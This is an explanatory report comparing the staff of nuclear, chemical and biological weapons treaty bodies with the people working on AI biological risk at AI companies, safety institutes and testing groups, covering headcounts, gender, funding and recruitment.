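Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state declares what material it holds and where, and inspectors visit the sites to count and weigh items, measure them with radiation detectors, and compare the results with the operator's records. They install seals and cameras so they can tell whether anyone moved material between visits. They also wipe surfaces and send the cloths to laboratories, because enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves traces that are hard to clean away.

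The inspectors check whether a country could have diverted enough material for a bomb. The IAEA's working threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. This helps them look for undeclared activity that ordinary accounting could miss.

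Diplomats at a review conference represent their government's position whether or not they find it convincing, while inspectors are international civil servants who report what they measured. Inspectors' findings reach diplomats at the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If inspectors cannot account for nuclear material, the Director-General reports this to the Board, which decides whether the state has broken its obligations and whether to take the case to the Security Council.

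Job titles can mislead. The Czech delegation in 2022 included a "Senior Safeguards Inspector", but she worked for the national regulator, which keeps the country's own accounts of nuclear material and deals with the IAEA's inspectors when they visit. The IAEA's Director-General, Rafael Grossi, is himself a career diplomat from Argentina's foreign service. In the provisional agenda of the 2026 conference, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the Director-General was listed to speak immediately after the UN Secretary-General, so the inspectors' work reaches the conference through a diplomat.

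### Attendance and gender across the treaties

Two studies each use a single method to compare delegations across the treaties. For *Still Behind the Curve*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Dalaqua, Egeland and Hugo (2019) counted men and women on the participant lists of 23 disarmament forums, mostly from 2008 to 2018. They also traced three of the largest forums back to 1980 and held focus groups with diplomats. For *Patterns of Participation in Multilateral Disarmament Forums*, Hugo and Egeland (2020) catalogued 13,696 registrations at 24 meetings between 2015 and 2018 for Norwegian People's Aid, a non-governmental organisation. The studies share two authors and use the same kind of source, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

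Women made up 33 per cent of delegates at meetings of all three treaties on weapons of mass destruction: the CWC's annual conference in 2016 (220 of 671), and the BWC's annual meeting (177 of 533) and the NPT's preparatory meeting (199 of 603) in 2018. The share was no higher at meetings on weapons banned on humanitarian grounds, at 33 per cent for cluster munitions in 2018 and 25 per cent for landmines in 2017. Diplomats had told Dalaqua and colleagues that humanitarian forums attract more women than those on strategic weapons. Dalaqua and colleagues suggest that the same community of diplomats attends both kinds of meeting.

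Women made up an average of 32 per cent of participants in meetings of more than 100 people, but only 20 per cent in smaller ones. Many of the smaller meetings were groups of governmental experts, which the UN convenes on subjects such as missiles or fissile material. Two of these groups, on ammunition and on outer space, had no women. Timing could explain part of the gap, because several of the small groups met before 2014, when the share of women was lower in every forum. But it doesn't explain all of it, because a group on verifying nuclear disarmament that met in 2018 and 2019 had only 7 per cent women.

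Dalaqua and colleagues conclude that governments with one seat to fill almost always send a man, and that women usually join as the third or fourth member of a delegation. Six of the seven states that sent one person to the NPT's 2018 preparatory meeting sent a man. In delegations of four or more, women averaged 33 per cent. In 2018, women were 34 per cent of delegates but 24 per cent of heads of delegation across the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the Conference on Disarmament and the NPT meeting.

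Hugo and Egeland found that the average share of women in delegations rose from 27.7 per cent in 2015 to 32.7 per cent in 2018. They weighted every delegation equally, whatever its size, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with a count of all delegates. In the 2022 NPT sample, 78 of 213 delegates (37 per cent) and seven of the 24 heads of delegation were women. Women made up 40 per cent of the foreign ministry and mission staff, but only eight of the 31 people from atomic energy bodies and regulators. These numbers are small and come from states early in the alphabet, but they fit the low share of women on expert panels. They suggest that sending more specialists could make delegations more male unless the institutions that employ those specialists also change.

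The CWC had the best attendance of the three treaties in ordinary years. Each of its annual conferences from 2015 to 2017 had 134 registered states, 69 per cent of its members, though not the same states each time. The figure rose to 79 per cent at the 2018 review conference. The BWC drew about 65 per cent. NPT attendance varied most, with 164 states registered for the 2015 review conference and 111 for the 2018 preparatory meeting. The CWC's permanent organisation might help its turnout, but the study cannot separate that effect from others, such as the location of meetings or the money available for travel. Registration also does not show whether a delegate spoke or stayed to the end.

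### What the BWC lacks without a technical staff

Inspectors give every member access to the same findings, whatever the size of its delegation. Bhutan's two diplomats can rely on an IAEA report about another country's uranium as much as Australia's 33 can. Nobody produces an equivalent report on compliance with the BWC. A small state that hears one government accuse another of a biological weapons programme has to trust one of them, ask an ally, or find its own experts.

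Inspections also create work for specialists inside governments. A regulator that receives IAEA teams has to employ people who understand nuclear accounting, and they can then advise the foreign ministry or serve as delegates. The same applies to a CWC national authority that files annual declarations. Under the BWC, a health ministry or laboratory may have excellent biologists, but most have no regular treaty work, and whether any of them goes to Geneva depends more on personal interest.

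The third advantage bears most directly on AI. The OPCW's Director-General could set up a working group on AI after consulting the Scientific Advisory Board, without needing every member to agree on its mandate. BWC members, by contrast, have been negotiating the rules for their proposed science mechanism since 2022. The OPCW's experts can cover part of the biological problem, since the CWC also controls toxins such as ricin and saxitoxin, but their remit excludes bacteria and viruses, the agents that worry AI companies most.

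Having a technical staff does not ensure that governments agree. The NPT has always had the IAEA's support, but its last three review conferences failed. In 2022, according to Kimball and Flatoff, Russia blocked a nearly finished document over wording on the safety of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, as technical a subject as the conference deals with. Inspectors also need access. According to the same article, the US and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 and from February 2026 complicated efforts to resume inspections of its sensitive nuclear activities. In such a case, the agency can report what it last verified and when, but diplomats have to negotiate the inspectors' return.

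## Who works on biological risk at AI companies, safety institutes and think tanks?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who work on AI biorisk. The closest figures cover AI safety as a whole, and the most detailed estimate is about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025. Biologists and biosecurity specialists fill an unknown share of those posts. The total also leaves out at least two organisations that work on AI and biology, SecureBio and RAND.

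### How the 2025 count reached 1,100

The figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and much of the AI safety field grew out of it.

The author searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website. Posts are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees make one post. The technical list, for research and model testing, had 70 organisations and 629 posts, or 604 without three organisations that had closed. The non-technical list, for policy, governance and advocacy, had 49 organisations and 500 posts, based on the author's guess at what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety. The accompanying tables add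 up to 645 technical and 489 non-technical posts.

In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical posts. If both estimates are about right, the field nearly tripled in three years.

Readers disputed the post's headcounts as both too low and too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 given in the post. He argued that the method measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which misses academics who do the same research without the label, and that many Chinese groups were absent. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at a university, thought the centre's count of 25 was too high, since perhaps only a quarter of those positions dealt with the governance of very advanced AI.

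The largest known gap is in the company figures. The tables list 105 posts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, with no policy posts at Anthropic. In early 2026, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles on behalf of a Bloomberg Opinion columnist. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the resulting column, the firm identified 373 safety staff at the same three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, about 3 per cent of their combined workforce. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times the 40 in the earlier count. Replacing 105 with 373 would raise the total for the whole field to nearly 1,400.

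The two company figures measure slightly different things. Glass.ai included people who protect users' mental health, temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimate too low, but they declined to supply their own. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, which may well be true but also makes the claim of an undercount impossible to check.

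MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to map the field in spring 2026, but the resulting count does not seem to be public yet. The contractor's personal *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describe how hard it was to avoid counting people twice. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, and some groups spend only part of their effort on AI. The 2025 count gives ten posts to China's AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that represents China in talks on AI risk, but the notes describe the association as having no staff.

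The only evidence of how many people work on AI and biological risk is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute calls its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* the largest study yet of expert opinion on whether AI chatbots might enable bioweapon use. The study drew on 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology. At least that many people have informed views, but many of them presumably work in universities or government laboratories and not on AI.

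### AI companies

AI companies' safeguards against biological misuse give some idea of whom they need to employ. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the developers of the most capable models, sorts the possible safeguards by function. Several require two professions to work together. To filter dangerous material out of training data, for example, someone has to judge which virology papers are dangerous, and someone else has to write software that finds similar ones in a very large set of documents. Training a model to refuse harmful requests requires the same combination.

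Other safeguards have little to do with biology or machine learning. Staff who watch accounts for suspicious patterns over weeks do work closer to fraud investigation. Checking that a customer is a real researcher at a real institute is compliance work. The brief also suggests that developers help synthetic DNA companies screen their orders, which would need people who can deal with another industry and with governments.

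Most of the people who build these safeguards are probably engineers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the leading companies separate safety research from production work. Researchers try out new methods, and production staff fit them into a product that must also follow instructions, write good code and get its facts right. Companies fill the production jobs largely from their existing engineering teams, so the person who maintains a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens is more likely to be a senior software engineer than a virologist.

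Biologists matter most in testing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the AI company ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could be used as a weapon. The company marked the plans against 14 elements that a workable laboratory protocol should contain. Writing such a list takes practical knowledge of how people reconstruct viruses. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the data don't support so strong a claim. The company itself notes the small sample and a significant outlier. The participants also had no laboratory, so the trial could not measure practical skill. Reflection had begun early laboratory trials for more capable models.

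Demand for senior biologists probably grows as models become more capable. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.8. The company added protections because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, but it judged that the model did not reach the next threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. A company can recruit volunteers to test the first kind of help. To test the second, it needs people who can tell whether an expert's new idea would work, and there are fewer of them.

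It is not known how many virologists, or how many former defence or intelligence officials, the companies employ. Companies that decline to give a total for safety staff are unlikely to break it down by profession. Job titles are as little help here as in the BWC lists, and Glass.ai had to look beyond the generic title "member of technical staff".

Company teams can also disappear quickly. OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, but dissolved it within a year. In February 2026 the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team resigned, citing pressure to set aside "what matters most". The contractor who mapped the field for MATS concluded that xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had almost no safety staff.

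### Safety institutes

The only comparable figures for government bodies are unofficial estimates from the 2025 count. Its tables list 75 posts at Britain's AI Security Institute (50 technical and 25 in governance), 50 at the European Union's AI Office, and ten at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They omit the institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. They also class all ten American posts as non-technical, which is odd because CAISI tests models.

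The three bodies do different work, so their sizes are a poor guide to how much biology each can handle. Britain's institute researches and tests models. The AI Office is part of a regulator, and the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. It therefore needs people who can judge whether a company's risk assessment meets the law. A virologist might design experiments for a government tester but review other people's experiments for a regulator.

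CAISI, the American body, could grow a great deal. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that a draft bill of June 2026 would give it US$100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's budget. CAISI would license private auditors to examine whether developers' precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. Biological misuse is one of those risks, so both CAISI and the auditors would need staff who understand it. But House Democrats had signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

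Institute staff also have to explain test results to ministers and officials, and the field is short of people who can do this. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know which agencies exist, how regulation works or how a legislature differs from a ministry. The interviewees thought people learned this mainly by working in government. Ambassadors in Geneva know how to get a paragraph through a committee but may need a colleague to explain basic laboratory terms such as "virus culture".

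Outsiders know much less about AI testers than about OPCW inspectors, whom every member state can vet in advance. No treaty lets governments vet the people who test AI models, though a government might reasonably want to know who judged a model sold in its country to be safe.

### Testing organisations and think tanks

SecureBio, a specialist testing organisation, recently produced BioTIER, a set of 542 questions that measures whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests and answers harmless ones. Fifteen people with PhDs, from fields including virology, microbiology and biosecurity, wrote the questions. Every question went through three rounds of expert review and needed unanimous approval. Models should refuse 249 of the questions for almost everyone and another 149 for general users, though they could answer the second group for verified scientists. The remaining 144 cover ordinary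 biology, which a model should explain to anybody.

Companies use such tests, so a few specialists at one non-profit can influence the safety decisions of several developers. Reflection's report on Beam, for example, includes BioTIER. Outside tests make it easier to compare companies' results, but a blind spot in a test affects every company that uses it.

METR, another American non-profit, mainly studies what AI systems can do without human help. Beth Barnes founded it after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barnes said in 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised money. Its expertise is in designing and running evaluations, and it can contribute to biological work without employing many biologists.

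Think tanks combine policy analysts with scientists from elsewhere. RAND, which is much larger than most, has measured how well leading models answer biology and chemistry questions. It also worked with Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which has only five posts in the 2025 count, on an index that rates specialised biological AI tools by capability, accessibility and potential for misuse. Two RAND centres, one for technology and security policy and one for emerging technology, prepared *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), a workshop report with seven authors.

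Smaller institutes rely on outside experts for biology. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has 40 posts in the count, most of them presumably for policy researchers. Its paper *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the question of how much AI might raise the risk of bioterrorism into six quantities, including the number of people with the means and intent to attack, the chances of technical and operational success, the likelihood of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The paper draws on past attacks, a forecasting survey and interviews with biology and biosecurity experts.

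The Forecasting Research Institute also recruited its 46 specialists from outside and asked 22 skilled general forecasters the same questions. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but the specialists answer questions framed by others. A GovAI interviewee can say that one of the six quantities is too high but may have less chance to object to the choice of quantities.

### The authors of two evaluations in 2026

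Author lists are the closest thing this field has to a participant list. The largest public laboratory trial of AI help for novices is a useful example because it needed many kinds of staff. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models, while the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

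The study needed people to run a biosafety laboratory, block AI websites on the comparison group's computers, judge results without knowing which group had produced them, and analyse the data. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the comparison group, but the difference could have been due to chance. A later statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest benefit from AI, with a success rate about 1.4 times as high on a typical task, but the range of estimates included no benefit.

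The table sorts this paper's 12 authors and BioTIER's nine by employer, using the first institution printed beside each name on the title page and counting each person once.

| Employer | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | BioTIER (Marshall and colleagues) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| SecureBio | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| METR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI companies, governments, universities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
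| All authors | 12 | 9 | 21 |

One SecureBio author also works at the Federal University of ABC in Brazil, and counting him there would move him to the last row of employers. The others each have one affiliation. Active Site and SecureBio are both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so 19 of the 21 authors work for two organisations in the same city.

The authors can't be sorted by field under a similar rule, because the title pages give no degrees or professions. Looking up each author's career would give results that depend on who has a web page and how people describe themselves online. BioTIER does give the fields of its 15 question writers, but at least six of those writers are not among its nine authors, so the author list omits much of the biological expertise behind the test.

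Of the 21 authors, only the METR employee works for an organisation in the 2025 count's tables. The tables omit both SecureBio and Active Site, although Active Site's trial took place that summer. This suggests that the usual estimates are much more likely to miss biological specialists than other AI safety staff, perhaps because compilers search for AI safety organisations and find fewer of those that began in biology.

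The two papers suggest that a good share of the published evidence on AI and biology comes from a small number of people outside AI companies and governments. They don't represent the whole field, because both come mainly from testing organisations. A sample of company reports would include many more engineers.

### Experience, gender and country

No survey of AI safety staff seems to report their ages, but the field's growth limits how long they can have worked in it. If there were about 400 posts in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, no more than roughly a third of the people in the field in 2025 can have worked in it continuously for three years. Some of the newcomers will have had long careers in other fields.

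Two other sources suggest that the workforce is fairly young. MATS's interviewees described many capable juniors and too few senior researchers to supervise them. In the *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, the largest group of respondents had five to ten years' experience in their main area of expertise, and the next largest had three to five. About half were academics, so people in government or company safety teams may be older or younger.

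The best available evidence on gender and country covers AI researchers in general. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a mid-2024 survey of people who had written AI papers. Eighteen per cent of respondents were women, compared with 33 per cent of delegates at meetings of the three weapons treaties in the years that Dalaqua and colleagues counted. AI biorisk teams may have a higher share of women than AI research as a whole, because biology attracts more women than computer science does, but nobody has published the numbers.

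A quarter of the respondents worked in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain, 8 per cent in China and 29 per cent in the European Union. Seventeen per cent worked in low- and middle-income countries, but only about 7 per cent worked in such countries other than China and India. African states alone sent 22 per cent of the delegations to the BWC meeting of December 2025. The survey was only in English and fewer than one in 12 invitees completed it, so the true geographic distribution may be somewhat wider.

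AI safety is probably narrower still. Most of the organisations in the 2025 count are American or British. Five Chinese organisations have 45 posts, about 4 per cent of the total, including ten at the association that may have no staff. The count is known to miss some Chinese groups, so the real share should be higher. Country of work is also a poor guide to nationality, since a laboratory in Massachusetts may employ people from many countries.

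### Funders and effective altruism

The best-known study of the field's social ties is a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they described a community rooted in effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a leading moral priority. Its members share networks and jargon, and rely heavily on trust and reputation. Ahmed and colleagues thought this helped a small group gain considerable influence over policy, but also risked making its members all think alike.

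Other evidence fits their account. The 2025 headcount and MATS's report on its interviews both appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. MATS found that a recommendation from a trusted colleague counts for more with employers than credentials, interviews or even publications. People who already know someone in the field can therefore enter it more easily, and fellowships exist partly to provide such contacts.

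A few philanthropic funders also recur. MATS, which trains researchers, thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for funding it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of effective altruism. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, includes Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute in its short list of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving also supports Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with 34 employees that lobbies legislators.

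The contractor who mapped the field also noticed that several people held senior positions at more than one organisation. They were frequent funders, who often become leaders or advisers of the groups they support. The contractor saw nothing improper in this, but a group will find it harder to ignore an adviser who also funds it.

Not everyone in the field has these ties. Companies pay their own staff, taxpayers pay the staff of government institutes, and a virologist who writes test questions under contract may never have heard of longtermism. No survey shows what share of AI biorisk staff identify with effective altruism. The title pages of the two evaluations do not name funders, so the sample above does not show who paid for the work.

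### Does the concentration distort the work?

Critics worry most that people with similar backgrounds will make the same mistakes, which in biology would likely mean overrating the importance of information. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the introduction to a series of essays, draws on conversations with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. It reports that AI researchers concentrate on how AI could help somebody build a weapon, while the biosecurity professionals start from what has kept such weapons rare, including laboratory skill and access to facilities. If the professionals are right, AI staff could spend years restricting knowledge that was never the main obstacle.

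The best reply to this is the trial by Hong and colleagues. They tested the assumption directly, registered their main measure in advance, and published a result that gave the alarm little support. A closed community defending a shared belief would have had reasons to avoid all three. The result doesn't settle the question in the practitioners' favour, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and participants often failed to get accurate answers from them on the genetic work.

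A different criticism concerns method. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reviews AI ethics and AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 to assess whether safety research accounts for harm to Black communities. Of 2,182 safety papers, 97 per cent appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing. About 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69 per cent of the ethics papers, and only about 1 per cent of the safety papers studied people. On this evidence, the field mostly accepts what it can measure by running a model against a benchmark. Computer scientists naturally prefer this method, but it is a poor way to learn what happens to people who use the model or live with its effects.

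Trials such as Hong and colleagues' are exceptions, and the companies' interest in them suggests that the criticism may be less true of biological risk. Marshall and colleagues defend the cheaper methods on practical grounds, because human trials are expensive and ethically limited, while a developer can run BioTIER on every new model. This explains why benchmarks are so common, but it doesn't make them a substitute for human trials. Strong scores on biology benchmarks were one reason to expect a clear effect in the laboratory trial.

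O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI safety gives too much weight to speculative dangers. When they asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3 per cent named an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. But this is limited evidence about biorisk, because the most common answer, at 11 per cent, was malicious use, which would include a criminal using a chatbot to grow a pathogen. AI researchers are also not specialists in biological weapons, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn against treating them as experts with special knowledge of the future.

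Defenders of philanthropic funding can point out that a testing organisation funded by grants has no commercial interest in whether a model passes, whereas a company that tests its own model does. But a grant-funded group may hesitate to publish something that undermines its funder's view of the risk. Hong and colleagues' result is some evidence against this if their funders take the risk seriously, but their title page doesn't show whether they do. Government funding avoids both problems but depends on politics, as the uncertain prospects of the American bill show.

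Hiring through trusted references is easier to defend as efficient than as fair. The people MATS interviewed had little time to supervise new staff and could not risk mistakes, so they relied on people whose judgement they knew. This disadvantages candidates outside the network. Someone with the experience of the veterinary research director in Kenya's BWC delegation could help judge whether a novice would really manage to grow a dangerous virus, but is unlikely to have a former supervisor in Massachusetts or California.

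*Epistemic Norms* recommends openness as a remedy. If researchers had to document their work, disclose red-teaming results and share their materials publicly, outsiders could check a small community's claims without joining it. The proposal suits most of AI safety better than biology. Marshall and colleagues want models to withhold the most dangerous knowledge even from verified scientists, with exceptions only for biosecurity specialists who have passed further vetting. Anyone who checks whether a model's answer to such a question would work in a laboratory has to see the answer. Independent review of the most sensitive tests therefore depends on who can pass the vetting, and if that vetting relied on the same personal references, the problem would remain.

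## How does each group recruit, train and keep its people?

AI safety employers like to hire people a trusted colleague has already supervised. Foreign ministries usually choose diplomats by competitive examination, long before anyone knows whether they will work on weapons. Diplomats typically stay with one employer and change subject every few years, while AI safety staff are more likely to change employers and keep working on the same subject.

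### From the entrance examination to Geneva

Brazil and India both recruit diplomats by public examination. Brazil's covers subjects such as law, economics, history and languages. India selects its diplomats through the same examination as its senior administrative and police officers. People with science degrees do pass, but the ministry may then post a trained biologist to a consulate and assign a lawyer to the BWC.

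New diplomats move through a series of postings, often with periods in the capital in between. Each ministry sets its own rules on length, but two to four years is common. A US technology officer whose account appears in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) had spent 12 years abroad before taking a two-year assignment in Washington. Italy's Leonardo Bencini was in Geneva for at least three and a half years, from the BWC review conference of late 2022 until August 2026.

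Diplomats often leave at bad times in the treaty calendar. Leandro Antunes Mariosi, a Brazilian diplomat, had assisted Ambassador Frederico Meyer since Meyer began chairing the BWC Working Group. He left for another posting in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By then the group had used 50 of its 60 working days, and Meyer had just told delegates that the text still open "may be the most difficult parts". Bencini left with five days to go.

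Disarmament diplomats in Geneva also tend to cover several treaties and sometimes other subjects. Guthrie expected many BWC delegates to spend much of the spring of 2026 on the NPT review conference. One former UN trainee at Cameroon's mission handles both disarmament and human rights.

There is a reasonable case for this system because much of the BWC negotiation concerns export licences, sanctions and who pays for what, and a diplomat who has worked on trade or aid may follow those disputes better than a virologist would. But a new arrival has to learn the treaty, its history and some biology while already representing a government.

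### Courses for new arrivals

Two United Nations programmes try to shorten that learning period. UNIDIR runs the *Disarmament Orientation Course* every year for diplomats who have just arrived in Geneva. Between 2019 and 2025 it trained 244 of them from more than 100 states, or about 35 a year. That is at most two or three people per participating state on average, roughly one for each time the state replaced its disarmament diplomat. The course covers biological weapons, AI, outer space, cyber security, autonomous weapons and conventional arms, so none of these can get much time.

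The United Nations disarmament fellowship is older and longer. The General Assembly created it at its first special session on disarmament, on Nigeria's initiative, to spread expertise to more countries, especially developing ones. UNODA's *Disarmament Fellowship* reports that over 1,170 officials from 173 states have taken part since 1979, an average of about seven fellows per state, or one every seven years. Each government may nominate one candidate a year, and UNODA considers the candidates' experience, their expected future duties, the training needs of developing countries, and regional and gender balance.

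Fellows attend lectures, practise drafting in simulated negotiations, do research and visit international organisations and the countries that invite them. According to the United Nations, the 2013 programme ran from late August to late October and ended in New York with the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The programme is still small, with 24 fellows in 2023 and 25 in 2024.

Women made up 25 of those 49 fellows (United Nations, 2024). Neither sex has exceeded 54 per cent of participants in the Geneva course. UNIDIR puts women's average share in disarmament diplomacy at 34 per cent, so both programmes train a higher proportion of women than governments send to meetings. Keeping these women in disarmament work would narrow the gap, but governments rotate many trained people of both sexes to other subjects.

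It is unclear how many fellows stay in disarmament. UNODA's *United Nations Programme of Fellowships on Disarmament at 40* refers to "many" former fellows in responsible posts, which is encouraging but vague. UNODA chooses people partly for the jobs they are likely to hold, so some would have reached those posts without the fellowship. The benefit can also take a long time to appear. For example, Do Hung Viet presided over the NPT conference 21 years after his fellowship.

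### Specialists who stay

Some officials spend their whole careers on weapons treaties. In the United States, Foreign Service officers rotate, but the State Department also employs civil servants, who can stay in one field in Washington. Mark Goodman, a physicist, retired in early 2025 after 30 years in nuclear policy at the department. Government laboratories can probably keep scientists just as long, because a toxicologist at a defence laboratory does not rotate between embassies.

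Specialists outside government also provide continuity. CBW Events' archive of daily reports from BWC meetings goes back to 2006, longer than almost any diplomat stays on the subject. Guthrie's website also hosts a catalogue of the Sussex Harvard Information Bank, a collection on chemical and biological weapons. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists 2,398 items from the OPCW alone. This work depends on a few people and on donations, so it is less secure than a ministry's own files.

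The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation", and its professional staff may normally serve no more than seven years. In 2003 it set an average turnover of one-seventh a year for staff subject to this limit. The job advertisement *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer* offers an initial two-year contract with six months' probation.

The OPCW's limit on how long staff can serve helps it recruit from many countries, because posts keep coming free. It may also send people with inspection experience back to their governments. But it forces the OPCW to replace people whose skills take years to acquire. In a November 2023 decision (OPCW, 2023), members acknowledged that the policy may limit the staff's ability to carry out their mandate. They therefore let the Director-General extend contracts by a year at a time, for up to three years and in no more than ten posts at once.

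In March 2025 the Executive Council went further and allowed former staff to apply for selected posts, normally after at least three years away, and serve another seven-year term (OPCW, 2025). They can return only once, and no more than 20 rehired people may be in post at any time. The Council will review the arrangement in 2027. Members kept the seven-year limit, so they evidently still think opening posts to new people is worth some loss of experience.

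### What the United States lost in 2025

On 11 July 2025 the State Department laid off more than 1,350 people. TRT World's *Will the State Department's loss of seasoned diplomats diminish America's global sway?* cites an internal memo that lists 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers. The cuts covered the whole department, and only some of those laid off worked on weapons. But about four in five were civil servants, who don't rotate between posts and so preserve knowledge when diplomats move on.

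Goodman described the effect on his own field in *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), an essay for The Steady State, a group of former national security officials. He wrote that the department had eliminated its entire office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy and that nobody with the necessary experience would remain to guide American participation in bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament.

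A laid-off adviser on chemical and biological weapons gave The Foreign Service Journal a more detailed account. The adviser had a doctorate in physical science, more than eight years in the department and a portfolio of non-proliferation projects worth over US$50 million. The adviser's office survived because Congress had created it by law, but the layoffs removed virtually all its working-level federal posts. Equivalent offices in the same bureau lost nobody, which suggests that the department did not spread the cuts evenly.

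In September 2025 eight Democratic members of Congress asked the Secretary of State who would now represent the United States at the OPCW, the Conference on Disarmament and the NPT review conference. Their letter, which Rep. John Garamendi's office published, also asked how long each person the department removed had served. Those figures would measure the lost experience much better than the total number of layoffs.

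The administration's reorganisation merged the State Department's bureaus for arms control and non-proliferation. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge of the merged bureau, told the Senate that the two had often been at odds and that the department was now leaner and better aligned (DiNanno, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026). Officials who spoke to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control, thought that replacing two assistant secretaries with one would leave fewer senior people with time for these subjects (*State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*).

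The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, saw some promise in another part of the plan, a new bureau for emerging threats. It thought that coordinating AI and biotechnology policy with the department's other security work should make that work more effective, but found the bureau's precise role unclear. This argument is about the department's structure, so it could be right even if the department had also dismissed people it needed.

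The achievements DiNanno listed were mostly visa denials, intercepted shipments and agreements on civil nuclear trade. They show that the merged bureau functions, but they are little evidence of how well it can handle multilateral negotiation. He also said his staff were working to make AI verification of the BWC possible very soon, which would need technical specialists of the kind the adviser described.

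Other evidence suggests that the loss was serious but incomplete. The United States sent a State Department physical scientist to the BWC session in August 2025, a month after the layoffs, and 17 people to the December meeting. But a large delegation can still lack experience. The critics' accounts come mainly from former employees and political opponents, and neither side has published figures that would show how serious the loss was.

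### Entering AI safety through a fellowship

People who enter AI safety commonly start with a technical degree and then compete for a fellowship, a period of paid research under a mentor. MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7 per cent), according to its unsigned analysis of the intake, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* A language model screened the applications and then scored those that remained against set criteria. The scoring eliminated 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants, before mentors chose among the rest.

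For fellowships in experimental work on AI models, research skills made up 50 per cent of an applicant's score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Offers went to 17 of the 445 applicants interested in policy and strategy, and to 107 of the 1,683 interested in experimental work. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the two groups overlap. Even so, a candidate with a diplomat's skills would probably find it harder to get in than a good programmer would.

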